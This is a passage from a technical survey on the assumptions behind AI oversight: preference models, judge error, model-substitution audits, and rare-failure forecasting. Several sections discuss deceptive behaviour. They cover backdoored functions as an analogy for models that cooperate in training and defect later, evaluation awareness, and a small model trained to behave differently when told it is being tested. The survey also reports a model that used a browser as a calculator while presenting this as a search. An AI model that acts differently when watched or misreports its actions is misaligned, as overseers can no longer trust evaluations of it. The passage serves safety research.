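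The class is defendable if the defender can almost always win. The trigger has to be random, because an attacker who could choose it would make the two cases symmetrical, which would make defence impossible.

A defender with unlimited computing power can almost always win exactly when ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. To do so, she learns a new function from about 1/(5ε) inputs labelled by the function she received. These inputs probably include none on which f and f* differ, so the new function tends to agree with f, even on the trigger. She repeats this with fresh inputs. If most of the learned functions differ from the received function on the input in question, she concludes that that input is the trigger.

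For halfspaces on 1,000 features and ε of one in a million, each vote uses about 200,000 inputs, and the proof guarantees the defender at least a 98% chance of winning. If ε is as large as 1 divided by the VC dimension, the attacker can take a set of points that the class can label in every possible way, label them at random and change one label. The defender can then only guess, because the other labels contain no information about the changed one.

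The general strategy takes exponential time, but any efficient learner for the class gives an efficient defence. The learner only has to work when some function in the class fits the labels perfectly, because the labels come from the received function. Halfspaces are easy to learn under that condition, so they can be defended efficiently even though agnostic learning of them appears to be hard.

Defence can also be easier than learning. Nobody knows whether an efficient algorithm can learn small decision trees from uniformly random examples alone, but Christiano and colleagues defend them by checking how many questions the tree asks before it reaches an answer. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 2^−40. If *f* asks *a* questions on the trigger and *f\** asks *b*, they disagree on at least a fraction 2^−(*a*+*b*) of inputs, so *a* + *b* is at least 40. *f* asks 20 or more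 questions on fewer than 0.1% of random inputs, so the defender can raise the alarm at 20 questions and will rarely be wrong.

Circuits of polynomial size can compute anything that an efficient program can compute on inputs of a fixed length. A defender with unlimited time could protect this class when ε is 2^−n, but Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing. The proof assumes that one-way functions and an efficient obfuscator exist. An obfuscator rewrites circuits so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two circuits with the same behaviour. The attacker obfuscates a pseudorandom function and changes its output on the trigger. Whether some natural class can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently is an open problem that UK AISI lists as central.

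Christiano and colleagues use the game as an analogy for a model that cooperates during training but not when it detects that training is over. In the analogy, f is a fully cooperative model and f* is the deceptive one. The analogy is imperfect because the deceptive model's trigger need not be random. They also find learning-based defences unsatisfying, because a similar learning process would have produced the deception. Checks on how a function computes its answer, like the one for decision trees, may carry over better to deceptive models.

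They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuit, but it might produce a network that is hard to understand in a looser sense. But an overseer may have the training data and a record of the whole training process, which the defender in the game lacks. Similar knowledge would defeat the circuit construction, because a defender with the pseudorandom function's original key could easily detect the trigger.

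## Assumptions about human judges, labels and independent errors

A tester-learner treats the expert's verdicts as the standard that a rule must match. But a filter that matches mistaken verdicts is itself mistaken, so an oversight guarantee also depends on assumptions about how people compare answers, what they want, how often they make mistakes, and whether several judges make the same ones.

### Preference models

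Companies often train language models on comparisons. A person reads two replies to the same letter and picks the better one, and an algorithm fits a score to each reply. Most such algorithms assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which each reply i has a positive score αᵢ and a judge prefers i to j with probability αᵢ/(αᵢ + αⱼ). A reply with score 3 then beats one with score 1 in 75% of comparisons.

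For choices among several options, the model is equivalent to an assumption called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this assumption, adding an option does not change the relative probabilities of choosing the others (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020, *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*). Suppose judges choose reply A twice as often as reply B, and the office adds reply C, which is A with one comma moved. The assumption requires that judges still choose A twice as often as B. But people who liked A will probably divide their choices between A and C, so each reply gets about a third of the choices.

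Pairwise comparisons can refute the model too. Suppose one expert cares most about accuracy and ranks three replies in the order A, B, C. Another cares about brevity and ranks them B, C, A, and a third cares about tone and ranks them C, A, B. If the office asks a randomly chosen expert each time, A beats B with probability 2/3, B beats C with probability 2/3, and C beats A with probability 2/3. The pooled preferences form a cycle even though each expert is consistent.

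Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that A beats B are α_A/α_B, so the product of the odds around the cycle is (α_A/α_B)·(α_B/α_C)·(α_C/α_A) = 1, whatever the scores. Here the product is 2·2·2 = 8, so no scores fit. A modest sample is enough to show this. For any scores, at least one step of the cycle has a true win probability of one half or less. If the office compares each pair 100 times and finds 67 wins at every step, that step had less than a 0.05% chance of producing at least that many wins.

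The model can also fail when the preferences contain no cycle. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds multiply to 2.25, so under the model A must beat C 69% of the time. A rate of 95% would refute the model even though the ranking is consistent.

In *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, Makur and Singh (2024) study how small a deviation from the Bradley–Terry model a test can detect when judges compare every pair of n replies k times. The deviation, ε, is roughly the typical difference between the true preference probabilities and those of the closest Bradley–Terry model. The smallest ε that any test can detect is of order 1/√(nk). With 100 replies and four comparisons of each pair in each order of presentation, the office needs about 40,000 comparisons and can detect deviations of around five percentage points, ignoring constants.

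Four comparisons give little evidence about a single pair, but the test combines the evidence from all pairs. The squared deviations sum to about n²ε², and chance shifts the estimate of that sum by about n/k. The test can therefore detect the deviation when n²ε² exceeds n/k, or equivalently when ε exceeds 1/√(nk).

Makur and Singh show that a deviation of order 1/√n from the Bradley–Terry model can be enough to make its ranking differ from a simple ranking by share of comparisons won. A test with a few comparisons per pair can detect deviations of that size.

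Seshadri and Ugander prove a matching lower bound of order n/δ² comparisons for pairs, where δ is the total variation distance from the model. If judges may choose from any subset of the replies, the lower bound becomes exponential in n. For 100 replies and δ = 0.1, it rises from about 10,000 choices to about 2·10^16, again ignoring constants. Judges could depart from the assumption differently in each of the 2^100 subsets.

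Data can therefore certify the Bradley–Terry model, up to a tolerance, for pairs that judges compare repeatedly. Makur and Singh note that data cannot test it on pairs that nobody compares. Many comparison datasets are even less able to test the model, because if each letter has only two replies, no cycle is possible and some pair of scores fits any preference probability. The office would need at least three replies to some letters before the data could contradict the model.

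Language models also act as judges, and their preferences fail the test. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in each of four sets: jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They tested a condition that must hold whenever a judge compares fixed scores plus independent noise: if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. In nearly all cases, the violations were too large for any single noisy ordering to explain, and they remained significant when the researchers held the wording and order of the question fixed. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

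A mixture of several consistent orderings often predicted the choices better, as with the three experts. But pairwise data may not reveal which orderings are in the mixture. Suppose half of the experts rank three replies A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50/50, as it would if all the experts tossed coins, and the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly with equal scores. If the office doesn't record who made each comparison, it cannot tell these two cases apart. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of training on preferences, reports a general result of this kind and says that identifying the groups requires rankings of three or more replies. In the example, full rankings would show that nobody puts B first.

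### Label noise

When the expert labels single letters as simple or difficult, the corresponding assumption is about how often she mislabels them. The fast tester-learner for halfspaces achieves its better bound, opt + ε, only under Massart noise, where her chance of mislabeling any given letter stays below some fixed limit less than one half. The office cannot tell from the algorithm's test whether the better bound applies.

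*Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for testing assumptions about label noise. The algorithm must accept, with high probability, if the inputs are Gaussian and the noise is Massart, meaning that each label is flipped with a probability no higher than some limit, here clearly below one half. Whenever it accepts, the halfspace it outputs has error at most opt + ε, even if the labels arose in some other way.

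The algorithm starts with a candidate halfspace from any learner that works under Massart noise. A rival halfspace disagrees with the candidate on some region of letters, and it does better only if the expert contradicts the candidate on more than half of that region. The tester has to rule out such a region for every rival, but checking rivals one by one would take exponential time. Goel and colleagues therefore sort the letters into thin strips parallel to the candidate's boundary and compare moments within each strip with their Gaussian values. This certifies the size of every disagreement region to within about 1%, plus ε. A further test accounts for the possibility that the expert errs more often on some kinds of letter than on others.

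When the tester accepts, it certifies that no halfspace fits the verdicts much better than the one the office has. It does not certify that the noise is Massart or that the verdicts are true. Suppose the expert marks every letter from abroad as difficult, including the simple ones. If a halfspace can reproduce this habit, the tester detects no noise, and the filter learns the habit.

The test also becomes slow when the noise approaches coin tossing. If every verdict is a coin toss, every rule errs half the time, so a learner that relies on this assumption can return any rule. A tester must still check that no halfspace does slightly better. Goel and colleagues prove that this check is as hard as the known hard cases of agnostic learning, because efficient algorithms cannot distinguish those cases from coin tosses.

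These results cover halfspaces with a threshold of zero. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) extends them to any threshold, with an algorithm that runs in time at most n raised to a power of log(1/ε). That is slower than polynomial, but known lower bounds suggest that learners that skip the test need about as long.

### Values and mistakes

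An expert who approves politely worded wrong answers may be mistaken, or she may care more about politeness than accuracy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of observation is enough to distinguish between such explanations without further assumptions.

Let π be a person's complete behaviour, or what she would do in every situation. We can describe her by a reward function R, which gives the value she places on each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns values into behaviour and includes all her biases. The description fits if p(R) = π. For any R, some planner fits, because a planner can output π regardless of the reward function. The same behaviour could come from someone who values nothing and acts from habit, someone who values exactly what she does and always succeeds,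 or someone who values the opposite and always fails.

More data cannot help, because the argument already assumes the observer knows π completely. Asking the person what she values does not help either, since her answers are part of her behaviour.

When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Given the true planner and reward function, a program can compute a person's behaviour and then, in a few more lines, output a description in which she values exactly what she does. This description is therefore at most slightly longer than the true one. Reversing the signs of both the reward function and the planner's response to it also takes only a few lines, and gives a description in which she wants the opposite of everything but behaves identically.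 Armstrong and Mindermann add, less formally, that the description we would consider reasonable is probably much longer than these, because it must record the strength of every bias.

Critics reply that this argument would also undermine simplicity in physics. The history of the universe could be described as a list of events, without any laws, yet nobody thinks simplicity favours the list. Perhaps the shortest description of a person's behaviour likewise includes her real values and biases. That would answer the informal part of the argument but not the sign reversal, which adds only a few lines of code. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a theory's weight, so if the true description were even 20 bits shorter, the prior would favour it by a factor of about a million. But changing the programming language can shift the lengths by more than 20 bits, so the result would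 depend on an arbitrary choice of language.

Another objection is that people judge each other's values and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people share assumptions not learned from observation, such as what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few would be enough to infer the rest from data.

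If αᵢ is the exponential of the value a judge places on reply i, then under the Bradley–Terry model she usually picks the reply she values more and otherwise errs at random. A judge who consistently overrates long replies still fits the model perfectly, and her bias ends up in the scores. Passing a test of the model therefore shows that scores fitting her choices exist, but not that they represent what she wants.

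Strictly speaking, the assumption that a judge's behaviour reveals her values can't be tested. An overseer doesn't need it when a question has a factual answer. For example, a tax office can look up whether a letter states the correct deadline, and it doesn't matter why an expert judge missed the mistake. The overseer still needs the assumption for questions such as which of two accurate replies is better.

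### Systematic judge error

In their safety case for debate, Buhl and colleagues expect a judge's random errors to cancel out over training. Systematic errors do not cancel out, because the judge repeats them whenever a similar case comes up.

An overseer can measure human judges' errors where the truth is known. The office can plant wrong answers among ordinary letters and count how many the expert approves. If she approves none of 300 randomly chosen planted answers, her rate of missing such answers is below 1% at 95% confidence. The assumption that she rarely misses them is therefore certifiable, and a few dozen approvals of planted answers would refute it.

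To apply the figure to questions whose answers nobody can check, the office must assume that she errs no more often on them. Buhl and colleagues note that judges' accuracy in mathematics may not carry over to such questions. An overseer can look for known biases in judgments on these questions but may miss unknown ones, and it is unclear how low the error rate has to be.

Some evidence suggests that favourable measurements do not carry over to more capable models. Several experiments seemed to show that simple oversight methods help people judge AI answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work of this kind in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) and found that the judges probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not. This advantage shrinks as models improve.

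*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that training makes the problem worse. If training rewards a model for answers that judges approve, its remaining mistakes will mostly be ones that judges overlook. Suppose the expert catches 95% of the kinds of mistake that the office plants. Training the model on her verdicts may remove all the kinds she catches and leave only the other 5%, so she would then catch none of the model's mistakes.

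Bowkis and colleagues suggest two substitutes for missing ground truth. Researchers can give non-experts questions that are hard for them but that experts can answer, or ask about completed research whose results the model has not seen. Both allow measurements on harder questions than planted errors do, but neither covers questions that no person has answered.

### Errors in unknown places

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, UK AISI, 2025) proposes the weaker assumption that judges are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which questions these are.

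He then changes the debate so that its result does not depend on where the errors fall. Alice argues for a claim and Bob argues against it. Bob may choose a set of questions with total probability at most ε under μ and replace the judge's answer to any of them with his own. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on any such set.

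Suppose the company owes tax if more than half of twelve signs are present, and eight are. The question about each sign has probability 0.1% under μ. If ε = 0.1%, Bob can reverse one answer, which leaves seven signs, and Alice still wins. If ε = 0.2%, he can reverse two answers, which leaves six signs, and she loses.

With ε = 1%, Bob could reverse all eight answers. A commenter on the post made this point more abstractly, arguing that questions relevant to any specialised subject may be a tiny share of μ, so Bob could rewrite every relevant answer and Alice could never win. The overseer would get no wrong answers about that subject, but no useful ones either.

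The choice of μ also matters because trained debaters may steer debates towards questions that judges get wrong. If judges err on only 1% of the questions that people normally ask them, but debaters steer half of all debates towards that 1%, the judges would be wrong in half of the debates. Irving therefore distinguishes the natural distribution of questions from the one that trained debaters produce. An overseer can sample the debaters' distribution by running the debaters, though she may not know the natural distribution.

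She can also test whether Bob keeps to his limit. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start of the debate, drawing questions from μ and asking the copy which ones he would overrule. This works only if the copy can anticipate what will matter later, which may be very hard.

The assumption about the judges is harder to test. Wei Dai, commenting on the post, asked how an experiment could verify ε without true answers to compare with. Irving replied that teams with more time and expertise can give more accurate answers, which provides some information about ε if μ is known. But comparing a judge with a panel only measures their disagreement. If they disagree on 3% of questions and the panel is wrong on 2%, the judge's error rate may be anywhere from 1% to 5%, and the panel's error rate is itself unknown. Irving also suggested raising ε until the debates stop producing useful answers,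 then lowering it slightly. He acknowledges that this bases ε on what debate can tolerate rather than on what safety requires.

So the bound on ε can be refuted by a better panel. It can be certified only relative to that panel's accuracy.

### Several judges

A common way to reduce error is to ask several judges and take the majority verdict. Suppose three judges each err on 10% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two err or all three do, which has probability

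3·0.1²·0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

The error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%. If the judges always make the same mistakes, it stays at 10%.

Most panels are somewhere in between. Suppose the judges share one verdict on a random half of the questions and judge independently on the other half. The majority then errs on 6.4% of questions, and adding judges hardly helps. A majority of eleven independent judges would err on 0.03% of questions, but a majority of eleven judges who share half of their verdicts would still err on 5%.

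The same calculation applies to an AI judge that checks an AI system's work. If the system and the judge each err on 10% of questions and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1%. If they always give the same verdict on a random half of the questions and err independently on the rest, both are wrong on 5.5%, and the judge misses more than half of the system's mistakes.

An overseer who knows the correct answers can test whether judges' errors are independent by counting how often the judges are wrong together. In 1,000 questions, two judges with 10% error should both be wrong about 10 times if their errors are independent, about 55 times if they share a verdict on half the questions and err independently on the rest, and about 100 times if they are identical. The overseer must also check larger groups, because errors can be independent within every pair of judges but not across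 all three. Suppose a wrong answer passes only if three judges, each with 10% error, all miss the mistake. If their errors are independent, this happens 0.1% of the time. But each pair could miss exactly 1% of mistakes together, as independence predicts, with the third judge always missing the same ones. All three would then miss 1% of mistakes, ten times as many.

Without known answers, an evaluator sees only how often the judges agree. Two independent judges with 10% error agree on 82% of questions. So do two judges who each err on 30% of questions and are jointly wrong on 21%. Adding judges does not remove the ambiguity. If a misleading phrase reverses every judge's verdict on 5% of questions, the pattern of agreement is exactly the same as it would be without the phrase.

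Whether judges' errors are independent can be tested only where the true answers are known, and even then only to within a tolerance and for the kinds of question tested. UK AISI considers independent errors unlikely among human judges, whose biases it describes as highly correlated between judges and over time. For language models, Chawla and colleagues found that two models with different overall rankings of moral dilemmas can still share one of the orderings in the mixtures that describe their preferences. Their study concerns preferences rather than errors, but it suggests that low overall agreement between two models is not enough to infer that their errors are independent.

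### Correlated evidence

Correlated errors are most harmful when an overseer combines many findings into one conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues consider AI agents that research whether the next model is safe. They imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model is not scheming, meaning that it is not pursuing a hidden aim. All ten may rely on the same theory of how models behave.

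As an invented example, suppose an overseer starts with a 50% probability that the model is scheming, and each paper halves the odds. Ten independent papers reduce the odds to 1:1,024, a probability of about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 20% chance that the theory they share is wrong, in which case the papers are worthless and the probability is still 50%. The overall probability is then 0.8·0.1% + 0.2·50%, or about 10%. The combined estimate of 0.1% would be about a hundred times too low, even if every paper reported its own uncertainty correctly.

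Bowkis and colleagues expect such correlations to be stronger in research by AI agents than in research by people, because the agents share weights, training data and reward models, but they did not measure the difference. They also warn that the correlations can change suddenly. If the next model learns to manipulate its own training, all papers that ruled this out become unreliable together, so past independence is weak evidence of future independence. They propose testing agents on collections of correlated events with known outcomes to see whether the agents can combine such evidence correctly.

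Debate has the same problem, since a prover can list many pieces of evidence that all come from one unreliable document. UK AISI lists it as an open problem to determine in practice whether pieces of evidence are independent, and for which subjects they usually are. It says the proof for the first version of prover-estimator debate assumes that pieces of evidence are uncorrelated.

The corrected definition of argument stability allows correlated errors, but this weakens the bound. In the example with eight signs out of twelve, ρ is 4, so if each of the eight has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion may be wrong with probability up to 4%. Two errors are enough to remove the majority. If the errors were known to be independent, the probability of two or more would be 0.27%.

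A debater can refute a claim that errors are independent by pointing to a shared source of error. UK AISI asks whether oversight methods could settle questions about independence through further debates of this kind. Failing to find a shared source would not prove that errors are independent, and the judges of those debates might have correlated biases of their own.

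## Assumptions about how the model behaves where it was not sampled

Suppose the tax office's expert never misjudges an answer, and the model got all 300 test letters right. To rely on that result in deployment, the office must assume that the provider serves the same model the office tested. It must also assume that the model either cannot tell a test from real use or behaves the same way in both, and that the model has no serious failures too rare to have appeared in 300 runs.

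### Whether the provider serves the same model

Many customers rent a language model from a provider and see only its replies. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) checks which model these customers are getting by comparing two samples. The auditor sends the same prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets of replies come from the same distribution.

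Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token (a word or piece of a word). Their statistic is the average agreement within the first sample plus that within the second, minus twice the average agreement between the two. Counting exact repeats would rarely work. A 50-token reply from a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens has about 10^255 possible values, so a small sample may contain no repeats.

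Suppose two replies from the trusted copy match at 12 positions on average, as do two replies from the provider, but a reply from the copy and a reply from the provider match at only 9. The statistic is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. As in the shuffling test for years and verdicts, the auditor rejects if the statistic exceeds 95% of the values she gets by shuffling replies between the two samples.

With 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against providers that compress the model's weights or add a hidden watermark to its text. It had much less power against a mild reduction in numerical precision. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and flagged 11. Some of the 11 differed from Meta's weights by more than an entirely different model would have.

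The statistic is the sum, over all positions and tokens, of the squared difference between the two models in how often each token appears there. It therefore misses differences in how tokens combine. If one model replies "yes, taxable" or "no, exempt" with equal probability, and the other replies "yes, exempt" or "no, taxable" with equal probability, each word is as common at each position for one model as for the other, and the statistic is zero on average. As with fooling distance, a pass covers only the differences that the chosen functions can detect.

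The assumption often fails among unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, checked 24 models sold by three such services, and 11 failed an identity test based on characteristic replies. On a set of medical questions, one model answered 84% correctly through the official service but only about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues add that passing the test once does not show that a service will keep serving the same model.

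Completeness is also difficult, because honest providers do not all run a model in the same way. They choose how random its replies are and may add standing instructions. An auditor who allows for these choices has to accept a family of distributions, which reduces the test's power. *API-TAIL* (2026) calibrates its audit on 16 to 19 legitimate configurations of each model. For every reply, it computes how surprising the text is under the claimed model, adjusts for any shift that affects all replies alike, and counts the replies that remain very surprising. With 200 requests, it raised a false alarm at most 7% of the time on each of 26 honest services. When a cheaper model answered 10% of requests, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test, calibrated on the same configurations, never detected it. But in one setting,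 *API-TAIL* also missed the substitution every time, even with 400 requests.

Rarer substitution is harder for any audit to detect. If the provider diverts 1% of requests at random, an audit of 200 requests has a 13% chance of including no diverted ones, so even a perfect detector would miss the substitution with that probability.

A dishonest provider can choose which requests to divert to another model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that asks a service to pick from short lists of numbers, letters or colours, because models differ in which options they pick most often. With 250 requests, the test usually detected a complete substitution among 16 models. But the paper notes that a provider could recognise such questions and send only those to the advertised model. Harmless configuration changes also made some unchanged models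 fail the test.

The auditor's task is much easier if the provider cooperates. *DiFR* (2025) notes that many ways of generating text produce the same distribution, but fixing the random number generator's seed leaves almost no freedom in the output. If the provider and the auditor share a seed, she can rerun a request and compare the replies token by token. Without cooperation, she can certify only that the model is roughly the same on the kinds of request she sent, and only if the provider did not recognise those requests as an audit.

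### Whether the model can tell a test from real use

The model may also recognise an audit, which researchers call evaluation awareness. To measure this, they can show the model transcripts, half from evaluations and half from real use, and ask it to say which kind each one is. If the model is right with probability a, the total variation distance between the two kinds of transcript is at least 2a − 1. This is because 2a − 1 equals the share of evaluation transcripts that the model labels as evaluations minus the share of real ones that it labels the same way, and the probability of any event differs between the two kinds by at most the total variation distance.

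If a model is right 90% of the time, the distance is therefore at least 0.8. With a 1% error rate in the evaluation, Mandap and colleagues' inequality for distribution shift would then give an upper bound of at least 81% on the error rate in deployment. An accuracy of 50% would not show that the distance is small, because a different question or a more capable model might yield higher accuracy. Data can thus refute the assumption that tests are indistinguishable from real use, but a model's failure to distinguish them does not prove the assumption.

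*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of test to 12 models, using 746 transcripts. It reports AUROC, the probability that a random evaluation transcript gets a higher "this is a test" score than a random real one, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. An AUROC of A implies a total variation distance of at least 1 − √(2(1 − A)) between the two kinds of transcript. Ignoring sampling error, the distance is therefore at least 0.31 based on the lowest score and at least 0.53 based on the highest.

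Some of that distance may be unrelated to testing, because the real transcripts came from several models. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a transcript explained 11% of the variation in scores, and they correct for only part of this. The wording of the questions also matters, since using one fixed set for all models lowered AUROC by up to 0.08.

Developers also count how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it may be in a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares this rate between safety evaluations and real traffic, and warns that a model's failure to mention a test is not evidence that it is unaware of one. Researchers with access to a model's internal activations can measure awareness from those instead. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) fitted a simple linear classifier to the activations of six models, and in all six it separated evaluation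 prompts from deployment prompts with AUROC above 0.7. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that a safety claim must specify which measurement it relies on, because different measurements capture different things.

A model may often answer "this is a test" even if it cannot distinguish tests from real deployment. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models estimated a 15% to 55% probability that they were being evaluated, even when their instructions described a real deployment. If a model's estimate is 40% in both settings, it cannot use that estimate to tell them apart.

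### Evaluations built from real traffic

A test can be made to resemble real use by building it from real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. GPT-5.2 called 5.4% of real traffic a test, compared with 5.1% of the simulated traffic and almost 100% of traditional evaluations. By the formula above, these rates give lower bounds on the distance from real traffic of about 0.95 for the traditional evaluations and 0.003 for the simulated traffic, though the true distance for the simulated traffic could be larger.

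The developer can also check the method more directly by comparing the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the rates after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues made this comparison in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* for 20 kinds of misbehaviour across several GPT-5 models. The median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5. Where a rate changed by at least that factor, simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 comparable cases, compared with 7 of 13 for an evaluation built from deliberately difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

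Williams and colleagues made their largest error for GPT-5.4 when predicting how often it would use a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that respond differently, and less to changes in what users ask.

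Simulating a coding agent requires another language model to imitate its tools. When that model had access to the original files and records of earlier tool calls, a classifier could hardly tell simulated runs from real ones. This supports the assumption, though another classifier might find a difference. OpenAI also says its simulations cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages.

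### Whether it behaves the same in both

A model can behave differently in tests and in real use only if something in its inputs distinguishes the two. Even then, a model may recognise a test and answer as it would in real use. But OpenAI reports that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

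Suppose one model answers every letter correctly, and another answers correctly except on letters dated after 1 January, which it always gets wrong. The office tests both in December with letters from its archive. Both models give the same answers to every test letter, so the office cannot tell from those answers which model it has, however many archived letters it tests.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the general result that any test accepts two models equally often if they behave identically on the finite set of interactions the evaluator can observe, even if they behave differently elsewhere. The probability of a test transcript is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's messages and the model's replies. These probabilities are the same for both models, so the test data have the same distribution.

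He illustrates this with simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. In the evaluation, blue guardrails always mark the safe bridge, but in deployment the guardrails are missing half the time. One agent always avoids the lava. The other does so only when it detects guardrails, and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. In 100,000 evaluation runs, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48%.

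Santos-Grueiro also gives an upper bound on such a gap. The total variation distance between the agent's behaviour in the two settings is at most √(2I), where I is the information, in nats, that the agent's observations carry about which setting it is in. If the guardrails are the only clue, I is about 0.22 and the bound is 66 percentage points. The total variation distance between the inputs gives a tighter bound here. Guardrails are missing in half of the deployment runs, so this distance is 0.5 and the failure rate can rise by at most 50 points, which the second agent comes close to.

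The theorem almost restates its assumptions, because it supposes that two such models exist. Its practical importance depends on whether training produces models of the second kind. Santos-Grueiro shows that it can, at least when the behaviour is trained deliberately. He trained a small language model to output one label when its prompt told it that it was being evaluated and another when told that it was deployed, and it did so for every new prompt he tried. But when he reworded these statements, the model gave the intended label only 16% of the time, so an evaluator who varied the wording would have noticed that something was wrong.

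The theorem also does not imply that the two models are equally likely. UK AISI notes that infinitely many functions fit any training data and that the learner's inductive biases determine which one it finds. An overseer who understood those biases could favour one explanation over another, but she would not have learned about them from the test data.

### Random audits and model internals

The office can avoid the theorem's fixed set of test interactions by letting the model answer all its real letters, then picking 300 of the finished answers with a random number generator. The model could not know when it wrote an answer whether the office would pick it, so the audited answers are a fair sample of the deployed ones, even if the model is very good at recognising tests. If all 300 are right, the error rate for that period is below 1% at 95% confidence.

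This does not contradict Santos-Grueiro. Two models that differ only on letters that never arrived remain indistinguishable, but the office wants to bound errors on the letters that did arrive. That is a weaker claim than one about what the model would do in every possible situation.

The audit covers only the period it samples, so the model that fails after 1 January would pass in December. The audit also comes after the model has acted, unless the office holds back the model's answers. If the model gives a disastrous answer to one letter in 10,000, an audit of 300 letters has only a 3% chance of including a disastrous answer.

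Another way around the theorem is to examine the model's internals, because two models can give the same answers but compute them differently. A linear classifier may show that a model represents the difference between tests and real use, but not that this representation affects its answers. Researchers can check for an effect by altering the internal values that carry this information during a test. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which such changes shifted safety-relevant behaviour. A shift refutes the assumption that the model behaves the same whether or not it registers a test. If nothing changes, the assumption may be true, or the researchers may have altered the wrong values. Even full access to the weights is not always enough to test the assumption, because cryptographically hidden behaviour can escape any efficient inspection.

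### Failures too rare to appear

Even if the test letters are a random sample of deployment and the model treats them no differently, the office needs about 3 million runs without a failure to show, by the rule of three, that failures are rarer than one in a million. A model that fails once in a million requests would fail about 10,000 times in 10 billion requests.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test by estimating the probability p that a prompt produces a harmful reply, rather than only recording whether it did. Many prompts that appear harmless have a small but measurable p. They use the highest values of p in a small test to forecast the highest value among many more prompts.

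The method converts each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and assumes that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls linearly as the score rises. It fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it to higher ones.

Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸ of producing a harmful reply, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. A straight line on this scale means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides the exponent by the same factor, which here is two. The forecast is then 10⁻² for the worst prompt in 10,000, 10⁻¹ for the worst in 100,000, and 10⁻⁰·⁵, or about 32%, for the worst in a million. A test of 1,000 prompts with one reply to each would probably have shown no harmful replies.

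Extreme value theory offers some support for the straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three types of distribution, and one of these, the Gumbel, gives a straight line. We have to assume that the scores belong to this type. Jones and colleagues checked this assumption by generating up to 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances and forecasting the worst of them from samples of 100 to 1,000. For efficiency, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time.

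These checks extend at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, and the test and deployment prompts came from the same source, so they do not show that the line stays straight for billions of prompts. An overseer can refute the assumption by collecting more prompts and finding a bend, but she can't confirm it beyond the prompts she has.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) points out that the forecast also needs a test set containing the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. If the model fails on letters in a rare dialect, and one letter in 100,000 is in that dialect, a test of 1,000 letters has a 99% chance of containing none. The forecast then covers only the other letters, yet a million letters in deployment would include about ten in the dialect.

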